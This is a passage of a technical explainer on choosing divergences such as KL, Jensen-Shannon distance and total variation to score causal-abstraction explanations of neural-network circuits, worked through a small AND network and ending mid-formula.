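# Choosing a divergence to score how well a circuit explanation predicts interventions

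## What is compared when a circuit explanation is scored?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. They can read every number inside the network, but they lack an account of the computation that is short enough for a person to follow. They usually look for one in a circuit, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a part of the network's computational graph that can reproduce the network's input-output behaviour on its own. An explanation is a simple program or causal diagram that describes what the circuit computes.

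Researchers test a circuit explanation by overwriting a value inside the network, making the matching change in the explanation, and comparing the outputs. A network's output is usually a probability distribution over labels or possible next words, so the comparison needs a divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Divergences in use include KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon distance, total variation, and Wasserstein distance. One experiment proves little, so a score also needs a rule for combining many results, typically their average or their maximum. The same explanation of the same network can pass under one divergence or combining rule and fail under another. Changing the definition of the output distribution can also reduce a large measured error to zero.

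### A network that computes AND

The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general form of it for interpretability. Its basic object is the causal model, which consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is the rule that computes its value from the values of others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are neurons and whose mechanisms come from the weights and activation functions. A logical formula is also a causal model, so the two can be compared. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

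Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, supply an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for True or 0 for False. Two hidden neurons and an output score follow:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

z = h₁ + h₂ − 1

A positive z means True and anything else means False. The value of z is 0.05 for (True, True), −0.5 for (True, False), −0.45 for (False, True) and −1 for (False, False), so the network computes logical AND correctly on all four inputs.

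In the proposed explanation, a variable V₁ copies the first input, a variable V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. The network is the low-level model and this formula is the high-level model. The circuit here is the whole network, but in a large language model it would be a small part, and most neurons would correspond to nothing in the explanation.

Connecting the two requires an abstraction map, which translates low-level states into values of the explanation's variables. Here h₁ stands for V₁, h₂ for V₂, and the sign of z for the output. On the four inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. It is 0.45 or 0.5 exactly when the first input is True, so the map sends those two values to True and the other two to False. A value such as 0.3 occurs on no input, and in the construction of Geiger and colleagues it has no translation. If two inputs produced the same h₁ but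 the explanation gave V₁ different values on them, no consistent map would exist, and the explanation would fail before anyone computed a score.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose an intervention sets h₁ to 0.45 on the input (False, True). The output can be predicted in two ways. The first is to run the network with the intervention and then translate its output. The neuron h₂ keeps its ordinary value of 0.5, so the score is 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, which translates to False. The second is to translate the intervention first and then apply the explanation. An h₁ of 0.45 means V₁ = True, and the second input is True, so the explanation computes True AND True, which is True. The two predictions disagree, so the explanation is wrong about this intervention even though it is right about every ordinary input.

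An exact abstraction is an explanation for which the routes always agree. Write L for the low-level model, H for the explanation, τ for the abstraction map on states and ω for the matching translation of interventions. The requirement is then

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i), for every intervention i that has a translation.

Mathematicians draw this comparison as a square, with the network along the bottom, the explanation along the top and translations up the sides. The square commutes when both routes from the bottom left corner to the top right give the same result. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) defines an explanation's error as the amount by which the square fails to commute. The other scores discussed here measure the same failure in different ways.

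The forced value of 0.45 is the value h₁ takes on the input (True, False). Copying an internal value from one run into another is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The run that receives the value has the base input, and the run that supplies it has the source input. The researcher makes the same swap in the explanation, setting V₁ to the value it has on the source input. Copying the value from a real run helps because "set V₁ to True" does not by itself determine what number to put into a neuron, and a made-up number might have no meaning in the rest of the network. Although 0.45 comes from a real run, no input gives h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5 at once, so running the network normally would never have exposed the disagreement.

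Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the explanation give exactly the same output. The AND network has 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs and two neurons to swap, which gives 32 interventions. Geiger and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.25%, which is 26 of 32.

That figure makes the explanation look better than it is. The explanation gives False on 24 of the 32 interventions, so a network that always output False would score 75%. On the eight interventions where the explanation gives True, the real network agrees twice. Both times the base and the source are the same input, (True, True), so the swap changes nothing. Whenever a swap should produce True and does change something, the network fails. Geiger and colleagues point out in their theory paper that interchanges with identical base and source measure only ordinary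 accuracy. A score that includes many of them gives credit for behaviour nobody disputed.

### The general form of the score

Counting exact matches is one member of a large family. The general score in *Causal Abstraction* has three adjustable parts: a function that compares the two translated results of a single intervention, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that condenses the individual comparisons into one number. For models with distributions as outputs, it is convenient to write this as

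score = Agg over i of D( H's output under ω(i), τ(L's output under i) )

where D is the divergence and Agg is the aggregation. Interchange intervention accuracy is the case in which D is 0 for identical labels and 1 for different ones, Agg is the mean, and the result is subtracted from 1 so that high is good. Putting KL divergence in the place of D gives another common score. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, arrive at the same two-step form, a distance between two paths followed by an aggregation function, and use Jensen-Shannon distance with the worst case.

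The distribution over interventions gets less attention than the divergence but deserves about as much. Even a toy problem allows so many interventions that someone has to decide how to sample them. *Causal Abstraction* describes a small network that checks whether two pairs of shapes stand in the same relation. The network has only 81 possible inputs but allows 531,441 interchanges that draw on two sources at once. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) describes a sampling scheme in which each internal coordinate enters the swap with probability p. At p = 0.1 the test covers mild disturbances, and at p = 0.5 it covers severe ones. Asiaee treats these as two different claims about the explanation, which seems right, because a fidelity of 95% means little unless one knows which interventions it was measured under.

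An evaluator also chooses whether to sample a low-level intervention and translate it upwards, or sample a high-level one and look for low-level settings that realise it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of each kind. An explanation with zero error on one has zero error on the other, but imperfect explanations can get different scores because the two procedures sample interventions with different frequencies.

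### Where the probabilities come from

A trained network run on a fixed input with a fixed intervention gives the same result every time. Asiaee states that the internal state is then a vector of values, not a distribution. A divergence compares distributions, so the evaluator has to introduce probability. There are three ways to do this, and a score can depend heavily on which one the evaluator uses.

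**The softmax output for one input.** Most classifiers and language models end with a softmax, which exponentiates the score for each possible output and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels and a single score z, the probability of True is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The researcher may compare the distribution from a single run directly with the explanation's output, or may first reduce it to the most probable label, as the AND example does.

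Passing the AND network's score through this function shows the difference. The explanation gives True with certainty for four combinations of hidden values. For each of these, total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, is the probability that the network assigns to False.

| h₁ taken from | h₂ taken from | z | Network's probability of True | Exact match? | Total variation |
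|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True, True) | (True, True) | 0.05 | 0.512 | yes | 0.488 |
| (True, True) | (False, True) | 0 | 0.500 | no | 0.500 |
| (True, False) | (True, True) | 0 | 0.500 | no | 0.500 |
| (True, False) | (False, True) | −0.05 | 0.488 | no | 0.512 |

Exact matching scores the first row as a full success and the last as a full failure, though the network's probabilities in those two rows differ by 0.025. Total variation gives all four rows about the same mediocre score.

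The two scores can move in opposite directions. Geiger and colleagues then apply one step of a training method that pushes the network towards the explanation's answers under interchange. Afterwards all 32 interchanges match, up from 81.25%. With the softmax reading, however, their published weights give an average total variation of 0.386 before the step and 0.392 after it. The step slightly raised nearly all the network's output scores. This carried the True cases over the threshold, but it also made the network less confident in the False cases, which are three times as numerous. The explanation became better at predicting the network's labels and slightly worse at predicting its probabilities, so whether it improved overall depends on which of these the user needs.

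If the evaluator draws inputs at random, the output is also random, even when the network gives a definite answer on each input. For example, the AND network outputs True a quarter of the time over uniformly drawn inputs. This distribution describes the runs as a whole, so it doesn't show which input led to which answer.

One high-level value can correspond to many low-level settings. For example, V₁ = True corresponds to both h₁ = 0.45 and h₁ = 0.5. Setting V₁ to True therefore does not determine the low-level intervention, and any rule for choosing between the settings introduces a probability distribution. Rischel and Weichwald require the modeller to specify this rule as an "intervention kernel", a distribution over the low-level ways of carrying out one high-level intervention. Their example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of several kinds. A doctor who prescribes a diet to change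 the total also changes the proportions, and the effect on health may depend on which diets were allowed. In the variants of their score that start from the high level, Zennaro and colleagues spread the probability evenly over all settings that fit, though they concede that this may be physically meaningless. In a neural network, an even spread could put most of the probability on activations that the map counts as "True" but the network never produces.

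### Mixing before comparing

Random inputs and random low-level settings, unlike the softmax, require the evaluator to choose whether to compare before or after combining cases. The evaluator can compare the network and the explanation on each case and then average the differences, or pool the cases into one distribution for the network and one for the explanation and compare those two distributions.

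Suppose a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the other half, always with certainty, and the proposed explanation is a fair coin. Pooled over inputs, both give 1 with probability 0.5, so the total variation between them is 0, a perfect score, even though the coin doesn't predict which inputs produce a 1. On each individual input, the network puts probability 1 on an outcome to which the coin gives 0.5, so the total variation is 0.5.

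Pooling outputs over inputs before comparing them can hide complete disagreement. If the explanation copies a single input bit and the network inverts it, they disagree on every input, and the total variation is 1 each time. But if 0 and 1 are equally frequent inputs, the output distributions pooled over inputs are identical, so the total variation between them is 0.

The general reason is a property called joint convexity. Let case k occur with probability λₖ, and let Pₖ and Qₖ be the two output distributions in that case. A divergence D is jointly convex if

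D(Σ λₖPₖ, Σ λₖQₖ) ≤ Σ λₖ D(Pₖ, Qₖ).

The left side is the difference after mixing, and the right side is the average of the differences before mixing. For total variation, the proof considers an arbitrary event A. The probabilities that the two mixtures give to A differ by the sum of the terms λₖ(Pₖ(A) − Qₖ(A)). If some terms are positive and others negative, they cancel, which is how mixing hides error. Replacing each term with its absolute value removes the cancellation and cannot make the sum smaller. Each |Pₖ(A) − Qₖ(A)| is at most the total variation in case k, so the inequality holds for every A, including the event on which the mixtures differ most.

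KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the ordinary Wasserstein distance are jointly convex too. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Combining the moves that work for each case separately turns one mixture into the other, and the distance moved is the average over the cases. Once the cases are pooled, a different set of moves may make that distance shorter.

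Jensen-Shannon distance, which both Rischel and Weichwald and Zennaro and colleagues use, does not obey the inequality. It is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and taking the root inflates small values. Suppose the network and the explanation agree exactly on 99 of 100 equally likely cases, and in the last they give two different outputs that occur in no other case. With logarithms to base 2, the distance in that last case is 1, so the average distance is 0.01. After mixing, the divergence is 0.01, so the distance is 0.1, ten times the average. Mixing cannot raise the distance above that of the worst single case, because the squared distance is jointly convex. The fair coin still gets a distance of 0 after mixing. A Jensen-Shannon distance computed after mixing can therefore be higher or lower than the average of the case-by-case distances, so comparing one paper's mixed figure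 with another's case-by-case figure can mislead in either direction.

Mixing over low-level settings works the same way. For example, in the AND network on the input (True, True), we can set V₁ to True by choosing h₁ = 0.5 or h₁ = 0.45 with equal probability. The network's label is True for the first and False for the second. Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error when the low-level versions of an intervention have very different effects. This holds for the AND formula, which gives True in both cases and has a total variation of 0.5 whether we mix the outputs first or average the separate scores. For total variation, mixing does not change the score if the explanation gives the same definite answer in every case being mixed. But an explanation that gave True or False with equal probability for this intervention would score 0 after mixing, because its randomness would match the mixture's.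 The score would then hide the ambiguity that the intervention kernel was meant to expose.

Mixing is still a legitimate test, but of a weaker claim. It tests whether models agree in distribution, whereas comparing them on each case tests whether they agree case by case. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, two laboratories use models of different detail to decide which patients need further examination. If the models agree in distribution, both laboratories send the same proportion of patients for examination, but they may send different patients. That is enough for planning the number of hospital beds, but not for deciding what an individual patient needs.

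A coin can also be a good explanation if its tosses are tied to the network's inputs. In the framework of Méloux and colleagues, part of the abstraction map translates the random inputs of the low-level model into the random inputs of the explanation. If the network copies an input bit, and the map identifies the explanation's coin with that bit, then the two agree on every input. The earlier fair coin failed because its tosses had no connection with the network's inputs. This suggests that evaluators should mix only over what is explicitly noise in the explanation, and hold everything it is meant to explain fixed during the comparison. If an explanation describes the effect of one word in a sentence and leaves the other words to chance, it may be scored on distributions over those other words, but not over the word itself.

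Checking agreement case by case is a stronger test than comparing distributions, but it is not always possible. One of the systems that Méloux and colleagues study is a simulated gas of 128 particles, with the gas laws as its explanation. The simulator generates fresh randomness on each run, and nothing in the high-level law corresponds to a particular run's random numbers, so they compare distributions instead. This problem does not arise for an ordinary network with fixed weights, run deterministically. The evaluator can run the network and its explanation with the same input and intervention and check whether they agree.

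## What do KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance measure?

On the input (True, True), the AND network gives True a probability of 0.512 and False a probability of 0.488, while its explanation gives True a probability of 1. The KL divergence from the network to the explanation is infinite. In the opposite direction it is 0.668 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The Jensen-Shannon distance, using base-2 logarithms, is 0.549 out of a maximum of 1.

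### KL divergence as evidence, code length and log score

Let P be the network's output distribution under an intervention, after translation, and let Q be the explanation's. The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Suppose a network gives outputs A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an explanation gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The ratios are 2, 1 and 1/2, and their logarithms to base 2 are 1, 0 and −1. Averaging these with the network's probabilities gives 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 bits, or 0.173 nats.

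Each ratio measures how strongly an output suggests that it came from the network rather than the explanation. The network produces A twice as often as the explanation does, so an A is 2-to-1 evidence for the network. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the outputs come from the network. The logarithms add across independent runs, so 40 outputs at 0.25 bits each supply 10 bits on average, or about 1,000-to-1 evidence. When the KL divergence is small, it takes many outputs to notice that the explanation is wrong.

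The 0.25 bits are also the extra storage each output needs, on average, when the code is built for the explanation instead of the network. An efficient code gives an output of probability q a codeword of −log₂ q bits, so common outputs get short codewords. A code built for this network uses 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B or C, which averages 1.5 bits. A code built for the explanation uses 2 bits for A or B and 1 bit for C, which averages 1.75 bits on the network's outputs.

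In forecasting, KL divergence is the gap between two average log scores. A forecast's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. When outcomes are drawn from the network's distribution P, no forecast has a higher average score than P itself, and the explanation's distribution Q scores lower on average by exactly KL(P‖Q).

This last reading helps when nobody can write down P. The gap equals the cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln Q(x) over the network's outputs, minus the network's entropy, which is the average of −ln P(x). The entropy does not depend on the explanation, so an evaluator can compare two explanations using samples from the system and a formula for each explanation's probabilities. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, use this to fit simple surrogate models to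 a simulated epidemic on a grid of people. Their best surrogate had an average negative log-likelihood of about 1,990 per simulated epidemic when they trained it on runs that included lockdowns, and about 8,400 when they left lockdowns out. The simulator's entropy is the same in both figures, so the difference of about 6,400 estimates how much closer the first surrogate is in KL divergence, even though neither divergence is known. In one example, the surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections.

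Cross-entropy is a poor substitute for KL divergence for judging one explanation on its own. Dyer and colleagues prove that, for a system with finitely many states, the share of interventions with a KL divergence of at least ε is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ε. This bound is weaker for noisier systems. If the system and the surrogate both toss a fair coin, for example, the KL divergence is 0 but the cross-entropy is 0.693 nats, so the bound still allows a divergence of 1 nat or more on up to 69% of interventions.

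### Zero probabilities and the direction of the comparison

If the explanation gives probability 0 to an output the network can produce, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is infinite for that output, and so is the KL divergence. A single False proves that the AND formula was not the source, and a code built for the formula has no codeword for False. A softmax gives every output positive probability, so any explanation that gives one answer with certainty gets an infinite score. The score is infinite whether the network gives the other answers a combined probability of 0.488 or 0.0001.

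Evaluators can avoid the infinity by replacing zeros with a small floor, but then the floor largely determines the score. For the AND network on (True, True), a floor of 10⁻⁶ gives 6.04 nats and a floor of 10⁻¹² gives 12.78. Requiring the explanation to include an expected error rate is more informative. A formula that gives its answer a probability of 0.95 scores 0.794 nats here, and the 0.95 is then a claim that the test can check.

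Reversing the direction of KL divergence changes which outputs count most, because the average is now weighted by the probabilities the explanation predicts. In the table below, one explanation puts almost all its probability on A, and another spreads its probability evenly.

| | A | B | C | KL from network to explanation | KL from explanation to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | | |
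| Narrow explanation | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even explanation | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The narrow explanation gives almost no probability to B, which the network produces half the time, and this dominates the divergence from network to explanation. The even explanation predicts C a third of the time, though the network almost never produces it, and this dominates the divergence from explanation to network. When an explanation gives one answer with certainty, this reversed divergence equals −ln of the network's probability for that answer, which gives 0.668 nats for the AND network.

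Papers on causal abstraction that fit explanations with KL divergence usually put the translated low-level distribution first. Dyer and colleagues do this, as do Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. The general score given earlier puts the explanation first, as Méloux and colleagues do, so using KL in it without swapping the arguments would reverse the usual direction. A reported KL score should therefore include its direction.

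### Jensen-Shannon divergence as information about a coin

Rischel and Weichwald define Jensen-Shannon divergence through a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, someone draws an output from P, and if it lands tails, from Q. The divergence is the mutual information between the coin and the output, which means the average amount that seeing the output reduces one's uncertainty about the coin. Written with the mixture M = (P + Q)/2, it is

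JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The two descriptions agree because M(x) is the probability of output x before you see the coin, and P(x) or Q(x) is its probability after you see it.

The mixture also removes the infinities. M(x) is at least half of P(x), so the ratio P(x)/M(x) never exceeds 2 and its logarithm never exceeds ln 2. The same holds for Q. Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore cannot exceed ln 2 nats (about 0.693), or 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It reaches this limit when P and Q have no outputs in common, because any output then reveals how the coin landed.

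Endres and Schindelin proved in 2003 that Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a metric. It is zero only for equal distributions, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate distribution is never shorter than going directly. The divergence itself violates the triangle inequality. For example, the divergence between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from a fair coin, so the two steps through the fair coin sum to 0.623 bits. After taking square roots, the direct distance is 1 and the two steps sum to 1.116. KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, so when researchers simplify an explanation in several steps, the total divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step.

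Rischel and Weichwald chose Jensen-Shannon distance mainly because it does not require anyone to decide how far apart two outcomes are. Its symmetry mattered less to them. They point out that an error measure can reasonably be asymmetric, since it should express how bad it is to predict one distribution when another is true. In their view, a modeller who knows the task should test the explanation on that task directly, and one who does not know it needs a general measure of resemblance. The drawback is that near misses get no credit. If a system always gives 20 degrees, an explanation that always predicts 21 gets the same maximal Jensen-Shannon score as one that always predicts 90.

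### The recognition game

Rischel and Weichwald also turn the divergence into a game that people could play with a real system. Player A chooses an intervention and tells player B, then secretly tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, A either carries out the intervention on the real system and measures the outcome, or samples an outcome from the model under the same intervention. B sees the outcome and states a probability p that it came from the real system. B scores 1 + log₂ p if it did and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it came from the model. If the logarithms were subtracted instead of added, B would score higher by betting on the wrong source.

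A player who always answers 1/2 scores 0. The highest possible average score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits, and B achieves it by stating the true conditional probability each time.

In this example, the AND network is the real system, its explanation is the model, and outputs are sampled from the softmax. On (True, True), B sees False in 24.4% of rounds. Only the network gives False, so B answers 1 and scores a full point. In the other rounds B sees True, which the explanation produces about twice as often as the network, so B's best answer is 0.339 and B scores only 0.076 points on average. B's average score over all rounds is 0.301, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits. Its square root, 0.549, is the Jensen-Shannon distance.

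A less skilful player scores below the divergence. If a person or a trained classifier can average 0.2 in fresh rounds, the divergence is therefore at least about 0.2 bits, apart from sampling error. A low score doesn't prove that the divergence is small, because B may have missed the difference. The game is most useful for systems that an evaluator can only sample, since with a softmax output the evaluator can calculate the divergence exactly from the two distributions.

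### What a neglected rare output costs

The two measures differ most on outputs that the network produces occasionally and the explanation nearly leaves out. Let the network give such an output probability p and the explanation give it q. Its term in KL(P‖Q) is p ln(p/q), which grows without limit as q shrinks. Its term in the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ p ln( 2p/(p + q) ) + ½ q ln( 2q/(p + q) ).

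As q falls from p to 0, this term rises from 0 to (p/2) ln 2. For an output that the network gives 1% of the time, the terms in nats are as follows.

| Explained probability q | KL term | Jensen-Shannon term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0069 | 0.0004 |
| 0.001 | 0.0230 | 0.0021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0461 | 0.0032 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0921 | 0.0035 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.2303 | 0.0035 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0035 |

Each further division of q by ten adds 0.023 nats to the KL term. The Jensen-Shannon term reaches 93% of its ceiling by q = 0.0001, and below that it is nearly the same whether the explanation treats the output as very unlikely or impossible. These figures are for single terms. The explanation has to put the missing probability on other outputs, which slightly lowers the total KL divergence. If there is only one other output, the total at q = 0.001 is 0.014 nats.

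Jensen-Shannon distance is poor at detecting when an explanation omits a rare but important output. If a model reveals a password once in a hundred runs, an explanation that omits this behaviour entirely but is otherwise right gets a distance of about 0.07 out of 1. KL divergence makes the omission hard to overlook, but it also separates probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², which no ordinary number of test runs could tell apart. In a language model with tens of thousands of possible next words, many small contributions from such differences can add up, so an evaluator who uses KL should check how much of the score comes from words with almost no probability under the explanation.

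KL divergence from network to explanation penalizes predicting an output that never occurs much less than omitting one that does. If the explanation gives 1% probability to an output the network never produces and is otherwise right, the divergence is only 0.010 nats, which comes from the 1% missing from the other outputs.

### Who uses which, and why

Any of these measures can identify a perfect explanation. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) gives a consistency result for every divergence that is zero exactly when two distributions are equal, including KL, Wasserstein and total variation. The choice of divergence matters when an explanation is imperfect, and researchers have mostly chosen one for mathematical convenience.

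Kekić and colleagues reduce a detailed simulation to a few high-level causes of one chosen quantity, such as the speed of the centre of mass of a set of weights joined by springs. They choose KL over Jensen-Shannon because KL has a manageable formula for normal distributions. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by d, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). Jensen-Shannon has no comparably simple formula because the mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal. The same difference in means gives a much larger KL divergence when the models are more precise. A difference of 1 gives 0.5 nats when σ is 1, but 50 nats when σ is 0.1.

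KL can also be split into parts. Kekić and colleagues divide their error into one part for how well the explanation predicts the causes and another for how well it predicts the outcome from the causes, which can show a modeller where the explanation goes wrong. The total is at least as large as the divergence for the outcome alone, so reducing the total also limits the error on the outcome.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) also uses a KL-based error and adds a second term to exclude trivial explanations. KL is also used in interchange intervention training, the method that brought all 32 of the AND network's interchanges into agreement with its formula. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a system that explains a classifier's decisions in ordinary language. It swaps values in both the classifier and the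 explaining system and minimises the KL divergence from the classifier's output distribution to the explaining system's. Because the classifier stays fixed, its entropy does too, so minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

Researchers who build on Rischel and Weichwald's framework use Jensen-Shannon distance. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, justify it by the guarantee that the error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their separate errors. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, use the same distance to relate models of battery manufacturing from different laboratories. Their models have finitely many variables with finitely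 many values, so it does not matter that the distance has no closed-form formula for normal distributions.

### Interventional KL divergence

A circuit researcher chooses the intervention and so knows exactly what changed. Outside the laboratory, someone else may have intervened, and the modeller may know which variables changed but not how. Ordinary KL divergence then penalises even a perfect model. For example, suppose X is a fair coin, Y copies X with probability 0.9, and a model describes both correctly. If someone fixes X at 1, the KL divergence from the changed system to the unchanged model is 0.693 nats, all of it due to the intervention.

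Wildberger, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, remove this penalty. They split the KL divergence into one term for each variable given its direct causes, drop the terms for intervened variables, and average the rest over the available interventions. In the example, only the term for Y given X remains, and it is 0. If the model has the wrong causal arrows, another term measures any dependence in the data that those arrows cannot represent. Like any KL divergence in this direction, the measure requires that the model never give probability 0 to something that happens.

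The resulting measure can detect causal errors that data without interventions can't reveal. A rival model in which Y is the fair coin and X copies Y with probability 0.9 gives the same joint distribution, so its KL divergence without interventions is 0. But when someone fixes X at 1, the real Y equals 1 with probability 0.9, while the rival model leaves that probability at 0.5, so this intervention contributes 0.368 nats. Wildberger and colleagues prove that, if the interventions reach enough of the variables, the measure is zero only when the model has both the right distribution and the right arrows. *Causal KL* (2021) describes an earlier method, which adds interventions to the model as extra variables with their own probabilities. The score depends on those probabilities, and the paper calls its first choices "somewhat arbitrary".

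Interventional KL adds little that is new for scoring circuit explanations. Wildberger and colleagues show that when the modeller knows the interventions and can reproduce them in the model, it equals the ordinary KL divergence between the two intervened distributions, averaged over interventions. Kekić and colleagues and Dyer and colleagues already use this average as their score. Interventional KL also compares models that share the same variables, so a circuit's states need translating first.

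Wildberger and colleagues give a guarantee for small values of the interventional KL. If it is at most ε, then for at least a share 1 − ρ of the interventions, the model's average for any quantity between −B and B is within B√ε/ρ of the true average. For this bound to guarantee that the probability of any event is off by no more than 0.05 in nine interventions out of ten, the interventional KL must be as low as 0.0001 nats.

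### One abbreviation for two quantities

Papers use "JSD" for both Jensen-Shannon divergence and its square root, Jensen-Shannon distance. Rischel and Weichwald use it for the divergence, though they call the divergence a distance when describing the recognition game. The 2022 and 2023 papers by Zennaro and his co-authors use it for the distance, but Méloux and colleagues describe that work as using the divergence. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguity by using D_J for the distance.

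In a toy model of smoking and cancer from the 2022 paper, the low-level model gives a 12% probability of cancer when an intervention stops people from smoking, and the simplified model gives 20%. The paper reports an error of 0.077, which is the Jensen-Shannon distance with natural logarithms. With base 2, the distance is 0.093. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.0060 nats, or 0.0087 bits, and the KL divergence from the low-level model to the simplified one is 0.023 nats. An evaluator who accepted errors below 0.05 would therefore reject the simplified model using either distance, but accept it using the KL divergence or the Jensen-Shannon divergence in either unit.

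Papers often omit the base of the logarithm. Rischel and Weichwald score the recognition game in base 2, but the error of 0.20 in their example of two air conditioners fits natural logarithms. In base 2 it would be 0.24. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues illustrate their training loss with KL values of 0.0307 and 0.0361. These match the distributions they print only if the logarithms are base 10, and in nats they would be about 0.071 and 0.083.

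## What do total variation and Wasserstein distance measure?

Total variation uses no logarithms, so its scores have no base to leave out. For a network's output distribution P and an explanation's distribution Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all outputs. It is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions with no output in common. Some authors drop the ½, as Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, so a published figure can be twice as large as it would be here.

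### The largest error about any event

In the earlier example, the network gives outputs A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the explanation gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The probabilities differ by 1/4 on A and 1/4 on C. The total variation is half the sum of these differences, which is 1/4.

This agrees with the earlier definition of total variation as the largest difference in the probability of any event, meaning any set of outputs. The difference is largest for the set of all outputs that the network produces more often than the explanation predicts. Here that set contains only A, which has probability 1/2 under the network and 1/4 under the explanation. Both distributions sum to 1, so the network's total excess on these outputs equals its total shortfall on the others, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences.

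Total variation also determines how often someone can correctly guess where an output came from. In the recognition game, player B stated a probability and earned a logarithmic score. Suppose B instead just names the source, after a fair coin has chosen between the network and the explanation. B does best by naming whichever gives the observed output the higher probability, and is then right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) uses the fact that this sum equals 1 + TV, so B is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. For the AND network on (True, True), B answers "network" on seeing False and "explanation" on seeing True, and is right in 74.4% of rounds.

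TV is most useful to a user of the explanation as a bound on errors in averages. Let f(x) be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the harm an output does. Its averages under the two distributions differ by Σ f(x)(P(x) − Q(x)). This difference is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals TV. Suppose a user picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the explanation, and losses lie between 0 and 1. The user's expected loss is then at most 2TV higher than with the best action, because the explanation can understate the chosen action's expected loss by at most TV and overstate the best action's by at most TV.

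The guarantee scales with the range of the quantity. For the earlier explanation that omits a password revealed in 1% of runs, the total variation is only 0.01, but if a leak costs a million dollars, the explanation underestimates the expected loss by $10,000 per run. Total variation also doesn't reflect the ratio between predicted and true probabilities. With two possible outputs, predicting 0.1% for an output with a true probability of 1% scores 0.009, and so does predicting 49.1% instead of 50%. The KL divergence from network to explanation is 0.014 nats in the first case and 0.00016 nats in the second.

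### Converting one score into another

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence in nats into a limit on total variation:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

In the example with outputs A, B and C, the KL divergence of 0.173 nats means the total variation distance can be at most 0.294, and its actual value is 0.25.

The proof that Canonne presents starts by picking an event and recording only whether it happened. Discarding the rest cannot increase KL divergence, by the data-processing inequality. The two distributions are now coins with biases p and q, and their KL divergence is the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². Picking the event with the largest error, where |p − q| equals TV, gives KL ≥ 2TV².

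Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality,

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)),

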